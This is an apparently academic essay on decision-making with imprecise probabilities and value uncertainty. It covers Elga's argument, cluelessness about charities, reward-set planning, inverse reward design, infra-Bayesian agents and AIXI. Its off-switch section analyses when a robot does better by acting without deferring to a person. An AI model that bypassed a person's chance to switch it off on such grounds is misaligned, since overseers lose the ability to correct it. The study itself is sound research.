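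Moss's account works better for uncertainty about values than for uncertainty about facts such as the weather. A patient might refuse the drug in March because comfort matters most to her, then refuse the painkiller in June because she has come to care more about living another year. Few people would call her foolish, even though she has less comfort and less time than she could have had. An assistant that refuses both treatments within a minute does not have the excuse that its values changed between the two choices.

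### Would the argument rule out incomparable goods?

Elga's argument is about credences, but a parallel argument works without them. Suppose the patient is making her own decisions, knows every relevant fact, and cannot settle on a rate of exchange between comfort and length of life. Any weight on comfort from 0.3 to 0.7 seems acceptable to her. The table for the drug and the painkiller still applies, with her weight in place of p. She may refuse the drug because it reduces her comfort too much, and then refuse the painkiller because it shortens her life too much. If Elga's premises are sound, a rational patient must have an exact rate of exchange even when she is uncertain of nothing.

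The trouble can arise in more ordinary ways. Sud credits Seamus Bradley with an example in which a person must add a small bonus to one of two options they cannot compare, and then choose between them. The friend who would visit the patient every day might have to decide now whether to arrange visits at home or at the hospital. If the friend arranges home visits and the patient then picks the hospital, the patient does worse than if she had the hospital with visits. Looking ahead doesn't help, because if the friend arranges hospital visits instead, the patient could still pick home.

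A defender of Elga could accept this result and deny that goods are ever incomparable. A theorem that Peter Hammond proved in 1988 supports this position. Under the theorem, a person must follow a complete ranking of the options if their choices depend only on the available consequences, treat every later decision as a fresh problem, and cover every finite decision tree. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Grilo, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, endorses Elga's paper, and one participant in the 2026 debate below it used the theorem to identify where the two sides disagree. Anyone who treats the two bets as a single choice among four packages already accepts that only consequences matter. To keep an incomplete ranking, they have to hold that past choices are relevant, and Elga uses Sally's case to argue that they are not.

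The comparison with incomparable goods therefore makes Elga's conclusion harder to accept, though it does not refute it. Someone who thinks that a person may rationally fail to rank a legal career against a musical one has to reject one of Elga's premises. The obvious one to reject is that Sally's past choice cannot matter, and anyone who rejects it for careers needs a special reason to keep it for credences. One possible reason is that there is always a correct credence but not always a correct rate of exchange. Elga's premises don't include this claim, and the reason would not apply to the assistant if V1 and V2 conflict because the question has no correct answer.

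Two replies in the forum debate develop the case for letting past choices matter. Evan LaForge argues that someone who knows Bet B is coming already faces four options, and should rule out "neither" and stick to whichever of the others they choose. Michael St Jules recommends accepting Bet A to be safe, much as Sud does, and compares the case to Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A selfish driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if he can tell that the traveller will pay him on reaching town. Once in town, a selfish traveller has no reason to pay, so he gets rescued only if he can commit to paying beforehand. People with precise credences can therefore need commitments too. The comparison shows that the ability to commit is valuable, but it doesn't show that Sally has a reason to keep her plan when the time comes.

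All these replies require the assistant to know which choices it will face later. LaForge and Sud both say that someone who refuses Bet A without knowing about Bet B, and then refuses Bet B, has been unlucky rather than irrational. But someone with a precise credence is protected even without warning. An assistant that always acted on p = 0.5 would accept the drug and then the painkiller, each on its own merits. This matters to an institution that makes thousands of decisions about comfort and length of life and can't foresee most of them. If it favours length of life in one decision and comfort in the next, its patients may lose some of both.

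The assistant could get the same protection by using 0.5 to settle every choice that its set leaves open. Elga would object that this is the midpoint rule again. Sud quotes a similar worry from the philosopher Cian Dorr, that nothing would then distinguish the assistant from one with a precise credence of 0.5. The two would make the same choices, but the assistant with a set could still tell the family that a different choice would have been just as defensible.

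### When a wide set permits almost everything

The wider the set, the fewer options maximality rules out. If a person has a vacuous credence in some claim, maximality permits them to risk $10 billion for the chance to win $1. Defenders of imprecise credences usually reply that real ranges are much narrower. The most serious version of the objection applies even when the range is narrow, because it concerns decisions with enormous stakes.

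*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) compares donations to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that this saved the life of a child under five for roughly every $4,500 donated. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with what they give, conclude that a donor with no special ties should choose the nets.

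Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow, even for a donor who cares only about doing good. The argument has four steps:

1. Everything an action leads to counts, however distant, and nearly all of the difference between two actions lies in the far future. A priest in Passau reported that his predecessor had, as a boy, saved another boy from drowning, and that the other boy was Adolf Hitler.
2. The evidence about these distant effects is too poor to justify precise probabilities. Mogensen cites work by Hilary Greaves on the nets. Saving lives might raise the future population or lower it, and either change might be good or bad. Private funding of nets may also have political effects that are hard to assess.
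3. A rational donor therefore has a set of distributions, and some of them put enough weight on harmful distant effects to make the nets the worse choice.
4. Maximality is a plausible rule for choosing with a set, and it permits both donations.

A simple model with invented figures shows how little imprecision the argument needs. Suppose that a donation for nets does 1 unit more immediate good than the same donation for wishes, and that it also has a distant effect, which is either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm. If q is the probability that the distant effect is good, the advantage of the nets is

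1 + 1,000q − 1,000(1 − q) = 2,000q − 999

The advantage of the nets over the wishes is positive only if q is above 0.4995. If q ranges from 0.49 to 0.51, the advantage ranges from −19 to 21, and both maximality and E-admissibility permit either donation. Γ-maximin permits only the wishes, because the worst case for the nets is −19, so the lives saved hardly affect the decision.

Part of this uncertainty is about value. Better evidence might show how the nets change the size of the population, but it might never settle whether a larger population makes the world better. A donor who can't answer that question may have to leave q open however much demography they learn.

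With a precise credence instead of a set, the donor would get an answer, but it would depend on the third decimal place of a number that nothing in the evidence supports. At q = 0.5 the donor should choose the nets, and at q = 0.499 the wishes. Grilo, who favours precise credences, concedes that the choice between very uncertain projects would then be close to arbitrary. He recommends research to reduce the uncertainty, but that doesn't help if no evidence bears on the question.

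### Accepting that most choices are permissible

Mogensen concludes that no compelling decision theory takes the far future into account, reflects the depth of our uncertainty, and still supports the usual priorities of effective altruists. One response is to give up those priorities. Common sense already lets donors choose between decent charities, so the result may not seem alarming.

But common sense and Mogensen's argument support that freedom for different reasons. Most people think a donor may support Make-A-Wish because generosity is partly a matter of personal choice. On Mogensen's argument, the donor may support it because saving children might be no better overall than granting wishes, and the same reasoning could permit burning the money. People who accept this argument can still choose on other grounds, such as a promise or a personal tie, but they can no longer say that they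 chose the nets in order to do the most good.

In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) distinguish the rationality of a choice from the rationality of the procedure that led to it, and argue that simple procedures are often rational for clueless people to use. For example, a donor might reasonably compare charities by their measurable effects, because attempts to calculate the other effects fail. The donor then avoids paralysis, but can't claim that the top-ranked charity is the better one to support.

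LaForge suggests looking for combinations of projects. Someone might be unsure whether the benefits of climate policy outweigh the harm from slower growth, and also unsure whether the benefits of promoting growth outweigh the harm from extra warming. Funding both might still beat doing nothing on every distribution, as with the drug and the painkiller. This requires two projects whose uncertainties cancel, and donors who know nothing about the far future have little idea which projects those would be.

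### Narrowing the set, or counting its members

If every distribution put q above 0.4995, maximality would require the nets. A donor could get this result by discarding the other distributions, but would have to defend excluding 0.499 while keeping 0.5. Avoiding such fine judgments was the main attraction of using a set. The choice between charities would also now depend on the arbitrary bounds discussed earlier.

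Another diagnosis is that maximality gives extreme distributions too much influence, since a single one can prevent an option from being ranked above another even when all the others support that ranking. A rule modelled on voting would avoid this. For example, the donor could choose whichever option has the higher expected value on most of the set. If q runs from 0.49 to 0.51 and equal stretches of the range count equally, the nets have the higher expected value on 52.5% of the range, so the donor would choose them. If the range starts at 0.48 instead, that share falls to 35% and the donor would choose the wishes. The result depends on both the bounds and the decision to count equal stretches equally.

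Majority voting also takes no account of how much better one option is than another, and it can produce cyclic rankings. Suppose each of three distributions puts nearly all its probability on a different value hypothesis, and the patient's options are ranked as follows under each distribution.

| Nearly certain that what matters is | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Home care | Hospital | Hospice |
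| Length of life | Hospital | Hospice | Home care |
| Independence | Hospice | Home care | Hospital |

Home care ranks above the hospital on two of the three distributions, the hospital ranks above the hospice on two, and the hospice ranks above home care on two. Taking a weighted average of the distributions would avoid this circle, but it would also bring back a single distribution. Mogensen and David Thorstad have examined rules inspired by voting and were not persuaded. For V1 and V2, no evidence shows how many votes each part of the range should have, either.

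### Setting aside what one is clueless about

In 2025 several researchers proposed *bracketing*. The donor sorts the effects of a choice by the people they fall on, finds the largest group of people for whom the options rank the same way on every distribution, and decides by that group alone. In the model, the children protected by the nets gain 1 unit for certain, while the distant effects could be good or bad. The donor therefore sets the distant effects aside and chooses the nets.

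This reaches the ordinary verdict without a precise credence, and it fits the common view that people do better when they focus on effects they can foresee. Jim Buhler mentions it in the forum debate as an alternative to acting on a precise guess. Grilo finds it very unappealing because it departs from impartiality. A supporter can answer that distant people matter just as much and are left out of the decision only because nobody knows how to help them. But the donor still lets a known benefit of 1 unit outweigh possible harms of 1,000 units, and so is no longer choosing what is best for everyone.

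Bracketing can also give conflicting answers. Suppose the nets have these effects, where x could be anything from −20 to 20.

| People affected | Effect of choosing the nets |
|---|---|
| Children now | 1 |
| Future group F | x |
| Future group G | −x − 3 |
| Future group H | x + 3 |

The total is 1 + x, which could be positive or negative, so the donor has to leave someone out. Leaving out H gives a total of −2, which counts against the nets, while leaving out F gives a total of 1, which counts in their favour. Neither remaining group can be made larger without making the comparison uncertain, so the donor needs a further rule to choose between them.

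The proposal is least helpful for the assistant's original problem. V1 and V2 disagree about what is good for one person, the patient, so considering people separately does not settle whether home care is better or worse for her. If the hospital would save her daughter a long drive, and nobody else were affected, bracketing would mean setting aside the patient's own good and choosing the hospital to spare her daughter the drive.

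## Sets of rewards in AI systems

So far the assistant has faced one choice at a time, or two in a row. Many AI systems make long series of choices, and researchers have worked out how such a system can plan with a set of possible reward functions instead of a single known one.

### Planning as a game against an adversary

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) is an early paper on planning with a set of possible reward functions. A Markov decision process is the standard model of planning over many steps. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. Later rewards count for less. Regan and Boutilier assume that the system knows the probabilities of the next state, but knows only that the reward function lies in a certain set. The set might come from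 limits a user has stated, answers to questions or observed behaviour.

Let f(s, a) be the expected number of times that a system following a given policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The policy's value under a reward function r is the sum of r(s, a) × f(s, a) over all states and actions, or r · f for short. Its maximum regret is the largest value of

r · g − r · f

over all reward functions r in the set and all rival policies g. Regan and Boutilier choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. They describe this as a game in which the system picks a policy, and an adversary then picks the reward function and the rival policy that make the system's choice look worst.

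The adversary has to use one reward function for the whole plan. The usual step-by-step planning methods don't work because they would let it pick a new one at each step, which would give it too much power. Regan and Boutilier's algorithm keeps a list of the adversary's replies. In each round it finds the best policy against the replies on the list, then finds the adversary's best reply to that policy and adds it to the list. It stops when the adversary has no better reply than those already on the list.

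Suppose the assistant's reward set contains only V1 and V2, and the assistant may randomise. It starts with home care (A), and the adversary replies with V2 and the hospital, for a regret of 10. The assistant's best answer is the hospital (B), but the adversary then replies with V1 and home care, again for a regret of 10. With both replies on the list, the best policy is a fair coin toss between A and B. Its regret is 5 under either hypothesis, so the algorithm stops. This guarantees that no other policy would have done better by more than 5 points.

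### Questions that shrink the set

The system can reduce its regret by asking questions such as "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the reward's current range. Either answer halves the range. The user doesn't have to name a number, because the system can rephrase the question as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble.

Regan and Boutilier compared two ways of choosing the next question. One halves the widest range of possible values for any reward. The other multiplies the width of each range by how often the system's current policy, or the adversary's, would take the rewarded action in the relevant state, then halves the range with the largest product, so it ignores rewards that neither policy would collect.

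They tested both on 20 random decision processes, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. A hidden true reward function supplied the answers. With the second method, the system's policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions on average, and it could prove that it had an optimal policy after fewer than 100. At the end, 67.8% of the total width of the ranges remained, so most of what the system didn't know about the reward made no difference to what it should do. Halving the widest range each time reduced the width to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly.

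The same pattern appeared in a more realistic task, in which a system shares computing resources between two servers as demand changes. The task had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations. A rival method, which planned for the worst reward function instead of the largest regret, asked questions about 68% of the combinations and produced worse policies.

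The simulated users answered every question correctly. Real users might also confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value, since a state can seem good because it leads to other good states. Regan and Boutilier leave that problem open.

The method's strength is that it picks the questions that affect regret most, but this becomes a limitation when no evidence can settle them. The assistant would soon ask whether comfort matters more than length of life, and if nobody can answer, its regret stays at 5. The method would at least show that further questions about unimportant details could not reduce that regret.

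### Treating a stated reward as evidence

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design* for cases where a designer has written a reward function but may have overlooked something. The system treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that a designer is more likely to state a reward if, in the situations the designer had in mind, it leads to behaviour that the intended reward would score highly.

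In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design", a designer gives a robot a reward for crossing grass and dirt to reach a target, but the robot then encounters lava, which the designer hadn't considered. The stated reward is consistent with some intended rewards that treat lava as harmless and others that treat it as disastrous. The robot samples reward functions consistent with the stated one and takes the route with the best worst case across the sample, so it goes around the lava.

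If two intended rewards agree about everything the designer had in mind, the stated reward is not evidence for one over the other. The robot therefore has to guard against the lava without any evidence that lava is bad, and it would be just as cautious about something new that the designer would have welcomed.

Developers of language models can use a similar safeguard, an *ensemble* of reward models. They train several reward models on the same human ratings, with different random starting points, and penalise answers on which the models disagree. Suppose five reward models score one answer 7, 7, 6, 7 and 6, and another answer 9, 9, 9, 2 and 8. The second answer has the higher average, but its lowest score is 2 rather than 6, so a cautious system would choose the first.

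An ensemble is only a small sample of the feasible reward set, and the training method determines which reward functions it contains. If training tends to produce reward functions like V1, all five models may agree on V1 even though V2 fits the ratings equally well. An ensemble also offers little protection against bias in the ratings, because every model learns from the same raters.

### Choosing one reward from the set

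Most systems avoid the difficulty of planning with a set by choosing one reward function from it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* traces this to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who in 2000 proposed choosing the reward function that makes the demonstrator's policy beat every alternative by the largest margin. A critic objected in 2010 that this treats the demonstrated policy as clearly better than the alternatives. For example, a patient who chose home care may have found the decision very close, but a large margin would represent her as strongly preferring it.

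Without some rule of this kind, a computer may return a useless reward function, such as one that gives every action the same score. That function fits any demonstration, because no action scores higher than the demonstrator's. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* instead chooses the reward function that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline policy that the developers know or assume to be much worse. The choice of baseline is therefore an assumption about value. If the developers used the hospital as the baseline for a patient who chose home care, they would be assuming that the hospital is much worse for that patient, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

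Another candidate is the centroid, or average point, of the set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses this approach and defines the feasible set under three models of how people act. In one, people always choose an optimal action, while in the other two they only choose better actions more often. Both the set and its centroid depend on the model. Averaging also gives equal weight to regions of equal size, which amounts to adopting a uniform prior over the set.

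Lazzati and Metelli object that most methods of learning rewards, including the most popular ones, treat an arbitrary member of the feasible set as the true reward without estimating how much harm a wrong choice could do. For each use of a reward function, they define a loss that measures how much the system would lose by making a given choice if a particular reward function were true. The system should make the choice whose largest loss across the set is smallest. When the task is planning, the loss is regret, and the rule is the same as Regan and Boutilier's.

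Lazzati and Metelli call the loss that remains the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for that task. Evidence that fits both V1 and V2 has an uninformativeness of 5 if the assistant can choose any of its original options or a mixture of them. The figure is 0 if only A and D, the two kinds of home care, are available, because A is better under both hypotheses. Uninformativeness therefore measures how much an unresolved question matters for a particular decision. Lazzati and Metelli say that if it is too high and no more feedback is available, the developers have to accept a weaker guarantee than a worst-case one.

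A system may also need to report a reward function instead of a plan. Lazzati and Metelli show that the safest one to report may lie outside the feasible set. If the set contains only V1 and V2, and the loss is the distance between the reported scores and the true ones, the best report is halfway between the two. It gives 5 points each to home care and the hospital and 4 each to C and D, which matches neither hypothesis. An assistant that then maximised the reported reward would in effect have returned to a single prior, because it would act exactly as if it had a credence of 0.5 in V1.

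### Forced choices that look like mistakes

All these methods assume that a person's choices reveal a single reward function, perhaps with some errors. Benavoli and colleagues examine what a machine learns from someone who has two utility functions and cannot always choose between them.

They model assistance as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends the other a message. A person knows her utility function, and her message is a record of her choices between options. From this record, a robot forms a probability distribution over the utility functions she might have. It then considers replacing the status quo, o, with a new option, x. It can put x into effect, do nothing, or defer to her, as in the off-switch game. If it defers, she either accepts x or switches the robot off and keeps o. The robot's payoff is her utility.

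In the basic version she has one utility function, ν, but may make errors. Her estimate of each option's value includes a random error with standard deviation σ, so she accepts x with probability

Φ((ν(x) − ν(o)) / (√2 × σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. She is rational if σ is 0. Benavoli and colleagues prove the following results, which first appeared in their conference paper *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025).

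| Person | Robot certain of her utility function | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Makes errors | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the numbers |

For example, suppose x is worth 1 to her, o is worth 0 and σ is 1. She will accept x about 76% of the time, so a robot that is certain of her utility function gets 1 by acting and only about 0.76 on average by deferring.

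Benavoli and colleagues checked these results in 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function, used it to generate 30 preferences with errors, and let four versions of the robot learn from them. One version kept only its single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would. It never deferred, which follows from the theorem because that robot has no uncertainty. The other three approximated the full probability distribution in different ways and made similar decisions, so a rough estimate of uncertainty worked almost as well as a careful one. The simulations covered only people with a single utility function.

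Now suppose the person is fully rational but has two utility functions, one for comfort and one for length of life. If she has to choose between options that she can't compare, she settles on a weight w for comfort and picks the option with the higher weighted average. She does not settle on quite the same weight each time. It varies around a mean of t, and a number s measures how steady it is. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which x beats y on comfort and on length of life. Benavoli and colleagues show that, when s is large, she picks x with a probability of about

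Φ((t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂) / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|)), where τ = √(t(1 − t) / s)

This formula has the same form as the one for a person who makes errors, except that the size of the apparent error depends on the pair of options and is largest when the two utilities rank them in opposite orders. The table applies this formula to the care example, with a mean weight of 0.55 and s = 25.

| Choice | d₁ | d₂ | How often she picks home care (A) |
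|---|---|---|---|
| A or the hospital (B) | 10 | −10 | 69% |
| A or the mixture of care (C) | 6 | −4 | 93% |
| A or home care with poorer support (D) | 1 | 1 | Always |

The robot infers that she values home care at 5.5 and the hospital at 4.5 but often picks the wrong one. Suppose the hospital is the status quo and the robot is certain of those two values. It expects a value of 5.5 from arranging home care without asking and about 5.2 from deferring to her, so it doesn't ask. But she has made no mistakes, and the robot's only evidence that she has comes from choices she was forced to make.

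The formula depends on how she picks her weights, but Benavoli and colleagues say that other accounts of forced choice have the same effect. They conclude that current methods of training language models on human preferences are flawed from the start, because raters usually have to pick one answer. Their argument shows that some apparent errors may be unresolved conflicts of value. Finding out how many are would require experiments that let raters decline to choose.

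### Letting people say that they cannot choose

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting a person select both options when she cannot compare them. In a demonstration, their software recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 such choices, up to changes of scale that do not affect the choices.

The robot must now compare payoffs made up of two numbers, one for each utility. One action *dominates* another if it is better on both utilities. If the robot defers, the person accepts x only if it is better than the status quo on both utilities, and otherwise keeps the status quo. Benavoli and colleagues state that deferring to a rational person is never dominated, whether or not the robot is certain of her utilities. They regard this as recovering the earlier guarantee.

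When the robot is certain, the result is easy to confirm, because the person accepts option x exactly when it dominates the status quo. Under uncertainty, the result depends on whether the robot averages over the possibilities. The proof applies the argument for a single utility function to each utility separately. That argument works because a rational person's choice gives her the higher of the two values. But if x is better for comfort and the status quo is better for length of life, no choice can give her the higher value on both.

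As a counterexample, suppose the robot thinks that two pairs of utility functions are equally likely to be the human's. On the first pair, action x is 10 better than the status quo for comfort and 1 worse for length of life. On the second, x is 1 worse for comfort and 10 better for length of life. The human can't compare x with the status quo in either case, so if the robot asks, she keeps the status quo and gains nothing. If the robot takes action x without asking, the expected gain is 4.5 on both utilities. Acting therefore dominates deferring, even though the human is rational.

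The normal distributions in the paper's model can have the same effect. If the gains on the two utilities are independent, each with a mean and standard deviation of 1, acting is worth 1 on each utility and deferring is worth only about 0.91.

The guarantee does hold for a robot that does not average over utility pairs. On any single pair of utility functions, deferring yields x if x is better on both, and the status quo otherwise, so acting without asking can never be better on both. A robot that keeps a set of utility pairs without assigning them probabilities, and rejects an action only if another dominates it on every pair, is therefore always permitted to defer. It may sometimes be permitted to act without asking as well, because deferring can be undominated without being optimal.

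Critics say that machines often lack the information for exact probabilities and should use sets of probabilities instead. Benavoli and colleagues reply that imprecise preferences and imprecise learning are separate issues. A robot can hold one ordinary probability distribution over the pairs of utility functions that a person might have, and so learn incomplete preferences by standard Bayesian methods. The robot can learn them this way, but the averaging it does when it decides undermines the guarantee in the counterexample.

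The analysis also assumes that the robot's only aim is to satisfy the person's preferences, so she has no reason to lie to it, and that the two have the same beliefs about the world. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees can fail if the robot's and the person's beliefs differ. In the version with one utility function, a penalty for sending messages is enough to stop a robot that is certain of the person's preferences from deferring to her, even if she is rational.

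The theory also concerns a conflict within one person who has two utilities. It doesn't cover what a robot should do if one of two value hypotheses is true and nobody can find out which.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

In all these systems, the set represents uncertainty about what is good. Infra-Bayesian agents also plan with sets, but theirs represent uncertainty about the environment, and the agents can score every outcome.

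*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be false. The strongest guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the true environment. A real environment may be too complicated for any of them to describe, especially if it contains other agents that react to what this one is likely to do. An infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them and a set of possibilities where it doesn't. It chooses actions by Γ-maximin but updates differently.

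Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind for simple repeated choices. Each member of its set has a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and a constant b, and values a plan with payoff f at

λ × (the expected value of f under μ) + b

λ starts at 1 and b at 0. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds to b the amount its plan would have earned in those histories, separately for each member of the set.

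This extra term removes the Γ-maximin assistant's reason to avoid hearing the rater's answer before it bets on her reliability. Suppose an infra-Bayesian assistant plans to bet regardless of her answer, and she says "comfort". Under the standard update, the bet's lower expectation would be −0.26. The infra-Bayesian update also counts what the plan would have earned if she had said "length of life". The two parts add up to 0.1 on every distribution. If the assistant refused now, its worst-case total would be −0.13, so it bets as planned.

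The assistant keeps to its plan because it still gives weight to an answer it knows she didn't give. Elga's argument about Sally's two bets would count against giving it weight, because events that didn't happen don't affect the money Sally can still win.

### What the experiments found

Aryal and colleagues first checked that their agent matches an ordinary Bayesian agent when its set has a single member. The two behaved identically in four tests.

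Aryal and colleagues then gave the agent two slot machines, or "arms". The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change at every step in ways the agent can't predict. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent could choose the first arm and average as little as 0.3, but only if it had an unfavourable prior. They note that a uniform prior would also favour the second arm.

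The agent learns nothing in this test, and would stay with the second arm even if the first kept giving rewards. Some agents that use sets do learn. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies arms that each have a fixed but unknown credal set over outcomes. In every round, an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set. Kosoy gives a learning algorithm for some of these cases and proves a limit on how far its results can fall short of the best guaranteed average.

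In another test, the agent faced Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. But it already knew the accuracy and all the payoffs, so the test involved no imprecision.

In the most informative experiment, an agent chooses between two arms, one that pays out with probability 0.7 and one with probability 0.3, without knowing which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better, but none for whether the world is risky. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always picks the arm with the highest expected value.

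| True chance that the world is risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that was almost certain of something false, but no better than one with an accurate prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. Caution helped only when the prior was badly wrong, and a designer who knew how likely that was would already have much of the information needed to choose a better prior.

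Reusing this agent for value uncertainty, with V1 and V2 in place of safe and risky worlds, would remove the feedback that agents get in these experiments, where they see a reward after every pull. An assistant that cannot tell whether comfort or length of life matters never sees its score. It would choose the same cautious option every time, like the agent in the first test with two arms, and could not learn from the outcomes how much value it had lost by being cautious.

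### A universal agent with missing probabilities

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) find a credal set in the theory of AIXI, which was not designed to have one. AIXI is an idealised agent that cannot be built. It considers every environment a computer program could simulate, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward.

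Some of these programs stop making predictions, and no general method can identify them all in advance. As a result, the probabilities of what happens next can add up to less than 1. The usual interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter suggest it could equally represent complete ignorance of what comes next. The agent's beliefs then correspond to the credal set of every distribution that shares out the missing probability.

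Suppose the programs give a probability of 0.5 to a future worth 10 and 0.3 to a future worth 2, and the remaining 0.2 is missing. If the missing part means death, and death is worth 0, the total value is 5.6. If it means ignorance, the probability of the better future is anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and the lower expectation is 6.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations give the same value when rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is always possible. The worst future is then an endless series of zeros, which is worth the same as death. The standard AIXI agent can therefore count as a Γ-maximin agent. The two values can differ for other utility functions. Under broad conditions, a computer can approach the lower expectation from below with ever better estimates, but it cannot always do this for the value under the death interpretation.

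This convenience does not show that the agent ought to be cautious, and Wyeth and Hutter say that treating missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. Their agent can use any of a wide range of utility functions, but its designer has to choose one. The credal set contains only predictions about what will happen.

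## Does uncertainty that no evidence can settle call for a set?

AI developers mostly use sets to guard against bad outcomes, or because their data fit several reward functions. Some philosophers go further and argue that anyone whose evidence is too thin for an exact credence ought to have an imprecise one. The argument seems to suit the assistant well, since it cannot find out whether comfort (V1) or length of life (V2) is what matters. Applied to that question, it has four premises:

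1. All the evidence the assistant could get is equally probable under V1 and V2.
2. The assistant's prior therefore settles the choice between home care (A) and the hospital (B) for good.
3. The assistant has no reason to favour one prior over another.
4. A state of belief should be no more definite than the reasons for it.

The conclusion is that the assistant should keep every prior it has no reason to reject. Most of the dispute is over the last premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Scott Sturgeon's version, that evidence and attitude "must match in character", so fuzzy evidence supports a fuzzy attitude at best. Mark Kaplan similarly thinks people who give every hypothesis an exact probability often fail to give the evidence its due.

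Sturgeon and Kaplan were writing about uncertainty in general, but whether the assistant had any reason to choose its prior matters more for V1 than for a coin, because no evidence can correct a badly chosen prior for V1. A badly chosen prior for a coin usually does little harm, since a few dozen tosses correct it.

### Could anything count as evidence about value?

The equal-likelihood cases described at the start hold, but each concerns an observer with one kind of data. It is harder to show that no evidence bears on a question of value. Vallinder describes several observations that might count as evidence. If you think someone is wise, hearing them call an act wrong should raise your credence that it is. If you think guilt tends to follow wrongdoing, your own guilt is evidence too. Moral theories may also have track records. Jeremy Bentham used utilitarianism to argue for equal rights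 for women and for decriminalising homosexual acts, against the prevailing opinion, and most people now think he was right.

Each of these works only for someone who already accepts a link between the observation and the moral claim. A person who thinks guilt merely keeps people obedient learns nothing from feeling it. Vallinder also points out that a supposed moral expert, unlike a meteorologist, has little or no track record to check before deferring to them. The assistant may therefore be unsure whether the daughter's opinion is evidence for V1 at all. If only some priors in its set treat her opinion as evidence, only those will change in response to it, which is closer to belief inertia than to a complete absence of evidence.

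People also change their moral views by thinking of something new. The son might realise that his mother dreads being a burden, which is neither V1 nor V2. Vallinder calls this awareness growth and argues that Bayesian updating cannot represent it, because updating only redistributes probability among hypotheses a person has already considered. So the assistant's view of the question might change even if no evidence could shift the odds between V1 and V2. This weakens the claim that the prior settles the choice for good, but it favours neither representation, since a set would need revising as much as a single prior.

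The premise about the prior is also limited to choices that depend on p, such as A against B, and using a set does not free those choices from arbitrary influences. With a range of 0.3 to 0.7, Γ-maximin selects the mixture of care (C), while E-admissibility permits either A or B. With a range of 0.3 to 0.4, both rules select the hospital. The choice now depends on the bounds and the decision rule instead of a single prior, and no evidence about the patient will correct those either.

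### Flat priors and how to count hypotheses

A Bayesian who uses precise credences can deny that all priors are equally good. If the assistant has no reason to favour V1 or V2, a credence of 0.5 in V1 seems better than 0.7 because it treats the two alike. The *principle of indifference* generalises this by assigning equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to think any one more likely than another.

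The result depends on how you count the possibilities. At p = 0.5, home care and the hospital are each worth 5. But "length of life" could mean either time alive or time alive and conscious. If both versions give every option the same score as V2 did, the distinction makes no practical difference to the patient's care, but the assistant now has three hypotheses, and indifference gives each a probability of 1/3. Home care falls to about 3.3 and the hospital rises to about 6.7, so the hospital is now clearly better instead of tied. Splitting comfort into freedom from pain and freedom from distress, and not splitting V2, would have favoured home care by the same margin.

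Flat priors over a continuous quantity have a similar problem. Suppose one point of comfort is worth x points of length of life, and the assistant knows only that x is between 1/2 and 2. A flat prior over x gives a probability of 2/3 that x is above 1, so that a point of comfort is worth more than a point of length of life. But the assistant could just as well put a flat prior over 1/x, the number of points of comfort that one point of length of life is worth. That number also lies between 1/2 and 2, so this prior gives a probability of 2/3 that a point of length of life is worth more.

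Chandler turns this problem into an argument against precise credences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out. Someone who suspends judgment about a quantity should treat equal intervals of it alike, and should also suspend judgment about any other quantity that describes the same thing. No single distribution can treat equal intervals alike for both x and 1/x, but the set of all distributions can. The problem also arises in climate models, which can describe ice in clouds by how fast it falls or by the inverse, how long it stays there.

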